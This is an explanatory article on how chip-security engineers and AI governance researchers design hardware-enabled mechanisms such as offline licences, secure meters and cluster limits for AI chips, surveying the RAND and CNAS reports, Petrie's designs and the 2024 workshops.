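# How hardware security engineers and AI governance researchers design chip mechanisms together

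## The two professions and the chip mechanisms they design

Companies train advanced AI models on AI chips, specialised processors connected by the thousand in data centres. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in such a chip, or in the equipment around it, that verifies or enforces compliance with a rule about the chip's use. A government that lets a company export chips to one country might want proof that they have not been moved to another. A regulator might want a trustworthy count of the computation that went into a model. Since 2024, engineers who specialise in the security of chips and embedded devices have worked on these mechanisms with researchers who study how governments and companies should govern AI.

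*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop in August 2024, gives definitions that members of both professions contributed to. It defines a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) as one that advances an AI policy goal, such as transparency, through functions embedded in the hardware that developers use to build and run AI systems. That hardware can be a network card or a switch as well as the AI chip. A HEM doesn't always require a redesigned chip, because an update to the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) can be enough if the chip already has suitable security features.

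Four mechanisms recur in this work:

- Verifiable training and inference: the hardware produces signed measurements of the work of training or running a model, so that an outsider can check a developer's claims without seeing the model itself.
- Verifiable cluster configuration: the hardware shows how many chips a developer has connected at high speed, and could also cap that number.
- Location verification: servers in known places time how fast a chip answers a signed challenge, which limits how far away the chip can be.
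- Offline licensing: a chip works at full capacity only while it holds a signed licence for a set amount of computation.

A more general proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would add a separate processor that checks the chip's activity against rules that can change over time.

### What each profession does

Hardware security engineers assume that someone will attack the device, and they work out what would happen. Much of their effort goes into the root of trust, the small part of a device that must work correctly for every other security check to be reliable. When a computer with secure boot starts up, the root of trust checks the firmware's cryptographic signature and blocks the firmware if the check fails. Engineers also study side channels, such as a chip's power draw, electromagnetic field and sound, which an attacker can measure and sometimes use to infer a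 secret key. To protect against physical break-ins, they design anti-tamper features such as casings with a mesh that detects intrusion, or circuits that erase keys when someone opens the box.

Hardware security engineers also test designs for weaknesses. Fox-IT's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* describes a test of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. The assessors checked, among other things, whether an attacker could make security measurements disappear unnoticed, and whether the chip's defences against fault injection (disturbing a chip to cause an error that an attacker can exploit) were sound. They found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out. Caliptra was designed specifically for security, so features that a chip maker adds to a processor built for speed may well have vulnerabilities too.

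Every defence costs money, and Serge Leef's slides for the 2022 Zero Trust Hardware Architectures Workshop presented chip security as something designers balance against economics. How much protection to buy depends on what an attacker stands to gain, which for a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) depends largely on politics.

AI governance researchers ask which activities need rules, who should be able to check compliance, what evidence would satisfy them, and which institution should have the power to act. An article in Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, treats computing power, or "compute", as something governments can regulate in AI alongside data and algorithms, and discusses the national and international legal difficulties. The field's best-known product is the compute threshold. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training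 has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

How well a threshold works depends on the accuracy of the figures compared with it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

A regulator might want a meter that counts the operations an AI chip performs. AI chips already contain performance counters that do this, but chip makers include them for debugging, and the user can reset them. The engineer has to design a meter that the user cannot reset and store its total in memory that survives a power cut. Flash memory does, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it cannot record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor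 that holds enough energy to save the last value if the power fails. Each meter covers only one chip, and a large training run uses thousands, so the regulator also needs to know that the developer has reported all of them. This is why cluster configuration appears on the list above.

Engineers also pass questions back to governance researchers. A small licence gives a regulator tighter control but makes the owner renew more often. Engineers can build for small or large licences, or design licences that several governments must issue jointly, but they have no special authority to choose among these options.

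Ansari argues that the two literatures rarely overlap, because policy researchers write about "kill switches" and on-chip meters without asking whether anyone can build them, what they would cost or which attackers they could withstand, while engineers seldom write about governance. This overstates the divide in the field as a whole in 2026, since six of the ten people who wrote the 2024 workshop's report are academic hardware researchers, but it does describe the gap that the collaborations set out to close.

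### Why hardware is a point of control

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object that only one laboratory can have at a time. Ansari, drawing on earlier policy work, lists three useful properties of compute: it is detectable, because training runs need large installations that draw a lot of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. Compute also matters a great deal to the result of training. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold every year over the preceding decade.

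Very few firms make the relevant hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands and a handful of others supply the manufacturing machines. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers conclude that only a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate to put a mechanism into every cutting-edge AI chip. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect laptops or cars.

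There are good reasons to be cautious about these mechanisms. In an early technical critique, Rohlf (2024) doubts that more compute reliably means more danger, and points out that a hardware-enabled mechanism protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one, because an adversary will use the chips that lack it. Factories are making more and more chips without such mechanisms. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started their own chip projects, which spreads chip design across more companies. Better methods for training across several sites would also make it harder to tell where one cluster ends.

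The concentration that makes hardware attractive may therefore not last. Ansari weighs this against the estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that development would take leading firms between 18 months and four years, and that roughly another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. On those estimates, a mechanism that needs a new chip design could arrive after the opportunity has gone. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues see less promise in major redesigns and highly value anything that engineers can retrofit to existing chips.

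### The security vocabulary

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, with what access and budget, and what the system must protect. Engineers want one before they design anything, because the requirement that a chip be "secure" leaves out most of the specification.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware feature that guarantees a level of confidentiality and integrity to the programs running inside it, so others on the same machine should be unable to read their data or interfere with their work. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' software without seeing the customers' data. In AI governance, a TEE could host a test of a model without revealing the model to the regulator or the test questions to the developer.

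Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity. The device holds a private key, ideally one that it generated itself, and the matching public key goes into a registry. When a chip reports how many operations it has carried out, it signs the report with its private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it in transit. This works only if the private key stays secret, because an owner who could copy it could sign false reports.

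The 2024 workshop's report precisely defines the terms for physical protection, which writers outside the field often use interchangeably. Anti-tamper covers any measure that makes physical interference harder. A tamper-proof measure makes tampering impossible for any relevant attacker, given their capabilities and budget, while a tamper-resistant one makes it too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure, such as the seal on a jar of food, lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened but does not prevent it. A tamper-respondent device reacts when it detects an intrusion, for instance by deleting its keys.

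Two of these definitions depend on the attacker as much as on the device. The same casing could be tamper-proof against a small company but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence service. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that some areas of research will need more rigorous definitions than theirs.

### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary chip security protects the secrets on an owner's device from thieves and spies. A HEM must keep working even if the owner tries to break it. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different kind of threat model, in which "the users themselves could be attackers", and almost everything difficult about these mechanisms follows from it. Aarne, Fist and Withers use "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that would rather not comply with a regulation.

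Unlike a thief, an owner has the chip in their own building, on their own power supply, for years. The owner can switch off the power, which disables any tamper sensor that depends on it. A battery inside the casing can keep the sensor running. Another option is a physical unclonable function (PUF) that derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the casing. If the owner opens the casing, even with the power off, the measurements change, the chip can no longer derive the key, and whatever the key had encrypted stays unreadable. Existing TEEs have no comparable protection, because their designers did not plan for an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects.

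The owner may also have thousands of identical chips. Rohlf points out that if one software flaw defeats every chip of a given model, the attacker only has to find it once, but if each chip has its own key that must be extracted separately, the total cost of the attack rises with the number of chips. He regards the second case as the best a designer can hope for. A useful threat model for a HEM therefore includes both whether an attack is possible and how much it would cost per chip.

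Engineers have designed against hostile owners before, but mostly on smaller devices and for lower stakes. Rohlf compares HEMs with digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films they have bought. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points to iPhones, which block unauthorised applications, and to video games, many of which rely on a security module in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any casing that keeps attackers out must also let heat escape. The iPhone's security has held up rather well, but, as Rohlf says, an adversary who wants to escape export controls will spend far more than someone who wants to unlock a phone.

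The owner still deserves protection, so a complete threat model for a HEM has to include a regulator who abuses the mechanism as well as an owner who evades it. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but contained a back door for government agencies. Worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues take it as a warning. They propose that HEMs disclose as little as possible and that chips might accept only updates that several countries have approved.

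### Three adversarial contexts

To decide how strong the protection must be, Aarne, Fist and Withers sort the possible situations by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. The 2024 workshop's report adopts their scheme.

In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. For example, a household would like a smaller electricity bill, but hardly any break the seal on their meter to get one. A large cloud company that reports to its own country's regulator is probably in a similar position, since a scandal would hurt it more than honest reporting does.

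Covertly adversarial attackers will commit substantial resources as long as they can keep the attack secret. A used-car dealer who winds back a mileage counter is one example, because the trick fails once the buyer knows. CNAS describes a reported example from the chip trade, in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

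An openly adversarial attacker will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out. A phone thief is a small-scale example, since the thief knows the owner has noticed and only wants the phone to work. A larger example might be a state that has withdrawn from an agreement and kept the chips.

These contexts need different engineering. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident as a promising next step and working towards tamper-proof designs in later generations. Tamper evidence could be enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time. Ansari goes further and argues that it is the right standard for governance hardware in general, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. The analogy is reasonable for the covert case, where the attacker fears discovery, but much weaker for the open one. The other parties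 can learn from a broken seal that an agreement has failed, but whoever broke it can keep using the chips unless the hardware can also disable itself.

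## Engineers working inside policy think tanks

Two American policy organisations published reports on AI chip mechanisms in January 2024. CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January, and RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for US government agencies, released a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, on 18 January. People with technical training helped write both, and the two teams arrived at much the same device, a chip that stops working at full capacity unless somebody keeps renewing its permission.

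Both teams were designing with the US government in mind. US export controls restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had recently asked for comments on technical features that might support the rules. The subtitle of the RAND paper refers to exempting items from the two export categories that cover those chips. The RAND team was therefore trying to work out what a chip would need to contain before the government could let a company sell it more freely.

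### Who wrote the RAND paper

Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* preserves RAND's web page for the 81-page paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman. According to the abstract, they start with the export-control goals that a mechanism could serve. They then work in the order a security engineer would, covering the threats to the mechanism, the ways an attacker might compromise it and the protections available.

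Kulp, the lead author, is a computer scientist. The *Gabriel Kulp* page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in AI that he has yet to finish. He is a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND. The report on the August 2024 workshop also lists him as affiliated with Oregon State University, and a footnote states that the opinions are his own, not those of RAND or its clients. The fellowship evidently let him publish with academic hardware researchers in a personal capacity.

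According to RAND's *Daniel Gonzales* page, Gonzales is a senior scientist with a doctorate in theoretical physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advises the Department of War and other agencies on subjects including cybersecurity, electronic warfare and the microchip supply chain. Heim worked on governance, and Lawfare's *Lennart Heim* page lists him as leading research on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The author list already included the mix of professions that later projects had to assemble through workshops and grants.

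### How offline licensing works

Kulp and his co-authors discuss two mechanisms. The first is selling chips in fixed sets, to stop buyers from combining them into large clusters. The second is offline licensing. Following the RAND paper, O'Gara and colleagues divide it into a licence, a meter and a throttling action.

The licence is a small digital file that allows a chip to do a stated amount of work. It is different from an export licence, which is a legal document. The issuer signs the file, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. The meter measures the work done. When the allowance runs out, the throttling action could shut the chip down, slow it, or restrict a single function, such as moving data to and from memory.

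*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and can block one that orders it to stop. A regulator who wants to stop the chip declines to send the next licence.

The RAND team listed many things that a meter could count. O’Gara and colleagues adapted the list, matching each quantity to the kind of work it reveals:

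| What the meter counts | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of model weights, intermediate results and batches of training data |
| Data moved over fast links between chips | Training or running a model across several chips |
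| Data moved over the PCIe connection to the host computer | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading data |
| Energy used | How busy the hardware is |
| Clock cycles | How busy the hardware is |

The RAND list also included elapsed time and time since start-up. The choice of measure determines which activity the licence limits. An allowance of traffic between chips would barely restrict someone running a small model on one chip, but a training run spread over thousands of chips would soon use it up. An allowance of clock cycles would apply equally to both.

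Ansari reports that Kulp's team thought the performance counters already in AI chips could serve as the meter. Those in Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, track arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. A designer would have to add logic that reads a maximum from the licence and enforces it. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against a hostile owner. Kulp's team suggested comparing several readings, which makes tampering with any single meter less useful.

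### Petrie's firmware version

James Petrie took up the RAND and CNAS proposals within a few months. He told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that he had been a firmware engineer at Intel, and he later listed his affiliation as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) observed that both reports were broad surveys that did not detail any one design. He detailed the simplest version he could think of, calling it "a somewhat opinionated best guess".

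His chip goes through these steps:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure (a negative number would fail) and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one, and does no computation until one arrives.
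4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number permanently and adds the allowance to the meter.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

O'Gara and colleagues credit Petrie with adding the device ID and the rising licence number to the RAND scheme. A signature prevents forgery, but an owner could still misuse a genuine licence. The rising number stops the owner from using the same licence repeatedly, and the device ID stops them from using it on many chips.

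Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because he wanted only to switch chips on or off, without distinguishing between workloads. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at one to two billion cycles a second would use up in about six to twelve days.

The memory for recording used licences constrains the design. Ordinary flash memory is too easy for an owner to rewrite. Petrie preferred on-chip fuses, which a chip can burn once and never restore. Many chips already use them to prevent a return to old, insecure firmware. But he guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. If each new licence burns one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years needs licences that last about 18 days on average. That is too long for a regulator who wants to be able to stop the chips within a day. Petrie suggested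 that the chip could instead send a fresh random request each time and accept only a licence that answers it, though this would make the system more complicated.

Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment by firmware update, including to chips already sold, perhaps a year. He compared the job with Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, which he thought was harder because that firmware had to detect what the customer was doing. A major limitation of his estimate is that he did not have the internal documentation for any AI chip. He inferred from a sentence about rollback protection in Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the necessary secure memory, but he could not tell how much of it was free.

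Firmware also doesn't protect a chip from someone with laboratory equipment. Petrie accepted this and concentrated on attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, such as exploiting a flaw in one signed firmware release. Unannounced inspections might catch physical tampering with individual chips. He also wanted people independent of the chip makers to test the system, because a manufacturer would prefer a cheap one that never inconvenienced its customers.

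### From firmware to silicon

Petrie returned to the problem in September 2025 with a proposal for new chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). A firmware lock has a few critical parts, and a capable attacker may need to defeat only one. Petrie would instead spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a minor but essential operation, such as routing a packet of data left or right. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, gains more only from a valid licence, and stops its operation when the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

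The case for this design depends on its being small. Most of a block is the circuit that checks digital signatures. Engineers have built compact versions with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator takes fewer than 100 gates. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors, which leaves about 3,600 for the allowance counter, the stored key and the operation that the block controls. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or about 0.5% of the chip.

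The 0.5% figure covers chip area, but not the cost of designing around the extra blocks or testing them. Area may not be a chip maker's first objection. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of these blocks could complicate the physical layout, and that a faulty one could stop a customer's chip from working.

The design also requires many licences, because each block generates its own nonce, a random number that it uses once, and accepts only a licence issued for that nonce. The nonces remove the need for fuses, and the chip holds no secret to steal because the blocks store only a public key. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need two billion licences a day. The signing key would be in constant use, which would make it harder to guard than a key that leaves a vault once a month. To address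 key theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing.

Data-centre operators may also object to the amount of data that each chip must send out. Petrie estimates it at roughly 10 kilobytes, and concedes that this could worry anyone who keeps their machines off the internet to prevent leaks. With his 128-bit nonces, 10 kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would require 160 kilobytes.

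Petrie designed the mechanism mainly to stop a secret, nongovernmental, billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treated stopping an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal. Ansari sees the design's redundancy as its strength and the lack of a single protective boundary as its weakness, since the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface. He considers on-chip metering in general plausible, but says nobody has a working prototype.

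Buyers would also have to trust the factory. Petrie suggests auditing the finished design and taking apart a sample of the manufactured chips to look for unauthorised changes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the available checks on chip production and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

### The CNAS report and its timetable

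Onni Aarne, lead author of *Secure, Governable Chips*, was a consultant at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that CNAS worked with on the report. His CNAS page lists degrees in computer science and data science from the University of Helsinki. Tim Fist was a fellow at CNAS, and CNAS's *Strategic Silicon* page lists Caleb Withers as a research assistant in its technology and national security programme.

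Aarne, Fist and Withers propose an "operating licence" similar to RAND's offline licence. They would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date, or if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one. The firmware condition would force owners to install a fix when someone finds a vulnerability. The three researchers maintain that much of the required technology is already on sale. Intel, for example, sells customers licences that unlock extra functions on chips they already own.

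The CNAS report mainly adds a plan for getting the RAND scheme built. CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the development and proposed rewarding them with market access. For instance, the Commerce Department would promise not to extend export controls to new countries if firms added a specified set of security features. Petrie suggested a similar incentive but tied it to test results, so that controls would be loosened if researchers searched for serious bugs and found none. His version would be harder to satisfy with a feature that exists mainly on paper. CNAS covered testing in a separate recommendation, which called for government red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) and a public prize for finding flaws in current chips.

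The report estimates that leading firms, with serious effort, would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, above all tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. If they had started in January 2024 and deployment had then taken another four years, enough protected chips would have been in use at some point between mid-2029 and the start of 2032.

Petrie's one-year estimate is consistent with this because it covers a firmware lock without the physical protection. CNAS had suggested early firmware licences as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Petrie used the same format for his firmware and hardware licences so that a government could set up its approval process with the weaker firmware version and keep that process when better chips arrived.

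### What others made of the licence

People soon proposed uses for the idea that the detailed designs don't support. Fist told Knight (2024), in Wired, that a protocol could permit the deployment of a model only after it had scored well enough on a safety evaluation. But the chip in Petrie's 2024 design cannot tell one model from another. A regulator could demand test results before issuing a licence, but the company could then use that licence to run any model. In 2025 Petrie still listed licences for particular models as future work.

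*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international "pause button" on AI development, cites Petrie's 2024 paper for a mechanism that counts arithmetic operations and shuts the chip down at a limit. Petrie's meter actually counts clock cycles, which accumulate at the same rate whether the chip is working hard or waiting for data. The difference hardly matters for a pause, but it would matter a good deal to a regulator who wanted to compare the reading with a legal threshold expressed in operations. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* uses licensing for yet another purpose, enforcing restrictions on where a chip may operate, which would require a way to locate the chip.

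### What the engineers did next

Several of the people involved kept working on the subject. Kulp was one of three lead authors on the August 2024 workshop's report and, according to his MATS page, is starting hands-on work to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure. Aarne wrote the 2025 paper on flexible guarantees with Petrie and two others. Withers and three others wrote the study of chip manufacturing that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026.

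Tao Burga, a fellow at IAPS, wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* with Fist and Vivek Chilukuri, which CNAS (2024) released that December. IAPS also published *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an implementation guide for officials that Avellar co-wrote. The guide covers only checks that a government could have working in about a year, the same limit Petrie had set himself.

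An engineer can work with governance researchers on a chip mechanism without joining a think tank's staff. The most detailed licensing design of 2024 came from Petrie, who was on neither author team. In his acknowledgements, he credits Kulp and Aarne with advice, Heim with comments on the draft, and Christopher Phenicie with information about the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls. Konstantin Pilz, who has co-written governance research on compute, suggested looking for mechanisms that need only a firmware change. That restriction shaped the whole design, and Petrie worked out what it implied for memory, licence size and testing. He did need people at the think tanks who could give useful advice on a chip design.

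The better argument for a resident engineer is continuity. Kulp could go from a policy paper to a workshop with hardware academics and then to prototypes, which a reviewer who comments on one draft is unlikely to do. One career is thin evidence, though, and he might have followed the same path from a university. Working at a think tank also doesn't close the information gap that limited Petrie's estimates. He had to guess from a product brief how many spare fuse bits an H100 has, a number that Nvidia's engineers presumably know.

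## Workshops that brought chip-security and policy researchers together

At a workshop, policy researchers can put the same proposal to a dozen chip-security specialists and hear most of the objections in a day. A think tank that hires one engineer gets only that person's knowledge, and chip security has many specialisms. Someone who can infer a secret key from a chip's power draw, for example, may never have designed an enclosure.

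Hardware researchers had already held workshops with policy experts on problems unrelated to AI. *CCC Releases Mechanism Design for Improving Hardware Security Workshop Report* (Hunter, 2023) describes a two-day workshop held in Washington in August 2022 by the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States. Experts in hardware and software security, economics and government policy looked for ways to design better hardware security features and get more companies to use them. Economists belonged there because even a feature that works won't improve security if nobody has a reason to buy it.

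### The April and August workshops of 2024

RAND held an online workshop on AI chips in April 2024, three months after it released the working paper by Kulp's team. The 13 participants came from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government, and considered four options for a mechanism.

The second workshop, in August, brought together researchers with backgrounds in hardware security, machine learning and policy, according to the report by O'Gara and colleagues. The report doesn't name a host, but it was almost certainly the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. In its review of 2024, the center mentions that it ran a workshop on compute governance on 15 August and was writing a white paper on the findings. Twenty people took part, including 14 professors who specialise in the security of computing hardware.

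RAND's group included people from the industries that would have to build a mechanism or buy chips containing one, and from government, which would have to enforce the rules. They were well placed to judge whether an option would be practical for organisations like their own. In August, 70% of the participants specialised in judging whether a mechanism would be secure.

Academics are also freer than a manufacturer's employees to publish what they think is wrong with a commercial chip. But most of them, like Petrie, are limited by working outside the companies that make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing anti-tamper methods on the high-performance chips used for AI training, but warn that this may be difficult unless the chip designers cooperate. As a fallback for early tests, they suggest using FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after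 buying them.

### Who wrote the August report

Six of the ten authors are academic hardware researchers: Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Ankur Srivastava. The other four are Aidan O'Gara, Will Hodgkins and two people from the think-tank work, Kulp and Petrie.

The report cites earlier work by some of the hardware researchers. Immler was the lead author of a 2018 paper on a protective envelope that needs no battery, and the report draws on it when discussing enclosures. Bhasin and Picek co-wrote a 2019 paper on working out a neural network's structure from the electromagnetic field of the hardware running it. The report uses that paper to support a warning that such attacks keep getting better.

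It is harder to tell what the other participants thought. If the Center for AI Safety was indeed the host, at most six of its 14 professors signed the report. The report attributes no opinion to any individual, and little record remains of any disagreement on the day.

### How the report examines a mechanism

For each of the four mechanisms, O'Gara and colleagues cover earlier research, technical details, classes of attack and open questions, in that order. Their technical discussion of verifiable training divides it into three jobs that need different equipment.

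Compute accounting is the simplest, since it needs only a meter and a private key for signing the total.

Workload classification means distinguishing AI work from other computing, or training a model from using it. A monitor might look at how many chips are used, whether they run steadily near full capacity, and how data moves between them. Engineers could write rules by hand for interpreting these signs, or train a machine-learning classifier on them.

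Detailed workload verification is the most ambitious form of verification. A regulator might want proof that a developer's training data contained nothing useful for building weapons, or that the developer ran the safety tests it promised. Proving this without exposing the model or the data would take something like a trusted execution environment (TEE).

The attacks fall into three classes as well. An owner could falsify the measurements, disguise AI work by mixing in irrelevant computation, or divide a project among several data centres or cloud companies so that nobody sees the total. Only falsifying the measurements requires breaking the hardware. The other two would succeed even if every chip worked as designed, so better chip security alone cannot stop them.

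One open question concerns how engineers divide up training. In a large run, only some chips handle the input data, so a verifier checking the dataset has to find those chips and show that it has missed none.

There are 24 such questions across the four mechanisms: eight on location verification, seven on cluster configuration, five on offline licensing and four on verifiable training. O'Gara and colleagues label only one, how a regulator should issue licences, as primarily a policy question.

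This reflects a division of labour that they set out early on. They assume that large-scale AI computing should be governable, verifiable, secure against sophisticated attackers and respectful of privacy. In their view, technical researchers should then create tools that AI developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use)". That makes it easier for a hardware professor to contribute without endorsing any particular law. It also means that the 24 questions are about how to build the mechanisms, while the report discusses whether governments should have this power in a separate discussion of privacy and abuse.

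The report also discusses running a data centre full of these devices. A casing that reacts to tampering will sometimes raise false alarms, and even a low rate per chip could disrupt a large cluster. If each protected chip raised one false alarm every ten years, the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster would get nearly three a day. If the casing responds by erasing a key that the chip needs to start up, each false alarm could take a working chip out of service.

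### From fixed sets to encrypted links

The section on cluster configuration shows most clearly how a policy proposal changes when people consider the equipment around the chip. Training the most advanced models takes many chips connected by very fast links, so limiting those links would limit the size of a training run.

RAND's fixed set was one way to impose such a limit. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each chip to connect only to others in the same pod. Data would move quickly inside the pod but only slowly in or out. A root of trust would protect the arrangement, and the chips would stop working if they detected changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip. A customer could still buy many pods, but would struggle to train one very large model across them.

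O'Gara and colleagues compare this fixed set with an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip could communicate with. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It would also enforce the cap, which a regulator could raise or lower. A customer with permission for a larger project would need a new authorisation, whereas the fixed set would require new hardware.

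Chips and network equipment fail often enough in large clusters that operators have to keep replacing them. This is particularly awkward for a fixed set of chips, because the pod shrinks with every failure if nobody can change its membership. If the operator can add replacements, the designers have to make sure that the same procedure won't admit an unauthorised chip.

Another difficulty, which also affects the adjustable cap, is that some component needs information about how the cluster is connected. Operators already get a detailed picture from management software, including Nvidia's programs for the training software, the network and the whole cluster. A cooperative owner could share the output, but an uncooperative one might find the software easy to tamper with. Individual pieces of equipment have much less information. A server's main processor has data about its own connections, while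 a network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly attached to it.

Data centres also have different network layouts and suppliers, and the suppliers' management tools may not match. Even if one supplier's tools could enforce a limit securely, engineers would have to adapt the scheme to every other combination of network layout and management tools.

O’Gara and colleagues therefore consider moving the control into the chip's outgoing traffic:

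1. Each high-performance AI chip encrypts everything that it sends to other chips.
2. A receiving chip can read the data only if it has the right key.
3. Whoever provides the keys can limit how many chips work together.

The network cards and switches would then carry data they couldn't read. They wouldn't need information about the cluster's layout, and in principle it would matter less who made them. When a chip failed, its replacement could receive its own key.

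Chip makers have a commercial reason to build most of this design. Encrypted links make it harder for a thief with access to the network to copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They are also probably necessary for confidential computing across several AI chips. Nvidia's H100 already contains circuits that encrypt traffic on its PCIe connection to the host computer. O'Gara and colleagues expected NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, to need similar circuits, and thought that later generations might include them. If not, chips could challenge one another at random to prove their identities, though this would probably be less secure.

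Even with encryption, changing a cluster's membership safely remains an open problem. The seven open questions on cluster configuration include whether a regulator can alter the limits remotely without creating an easy way around them, and whether an operator can securely swap in new hardware. The organisation that provides the keys would also become a target, since anyone who took control of it might be able to disrupt legitimate work.

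There are more basic weaknesses. An owner might be able to send data around the protected links, though more slowly. A small number of compromised devices might also be enough to join clusters that are supposed to be separate, whereas in Rohlf's best case the cost of an attack rises with the number of chips. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken any limit on fast ones, even if the hardware was secure.

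The objections about switches and broken chips sound like an engineer's, but the record doesn't show that the hardware professors were responsible for the whole change of direction. O'Gara and colleagues cite *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) for encrypted links. That report, an early description of FlexHEG, is dated 23 August 2024, eight days after the workshop at the Center for AI Safety. Petrie is an author of both reports. He may have brought the idea to the workshop, or taken something from the workshop into the FlexHEG work.

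### The list of components

The report's last main section works through the parts that the four mechanisms would share. Ordinary computers already contain versions of many of them.

| Component | Its job in a mechanism | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted cryptography module | Stores keys and signs or encrypts data in a small, separate unit | Resisting attempts to extract the key |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Runs measurements and tests whose results an outsider can trust | Avoiding leaks and delays, and combining results from many chips |
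| Monotonic counter | Keeps a total that can rise but never fall, even without power | Saving the total when power fails at a bad moment |
| Secure meter | Counts arithmetic, memory traffic or data leaving the chip | Preventing the user from resetting it |
| Secure memory | Holds keys, licences and records permanently | Ensuring that only the intended part of the chip can read or write it |
| Real-time clock | Lets a licence expire on a date | Resisting attempts to speed it up or slow it down |
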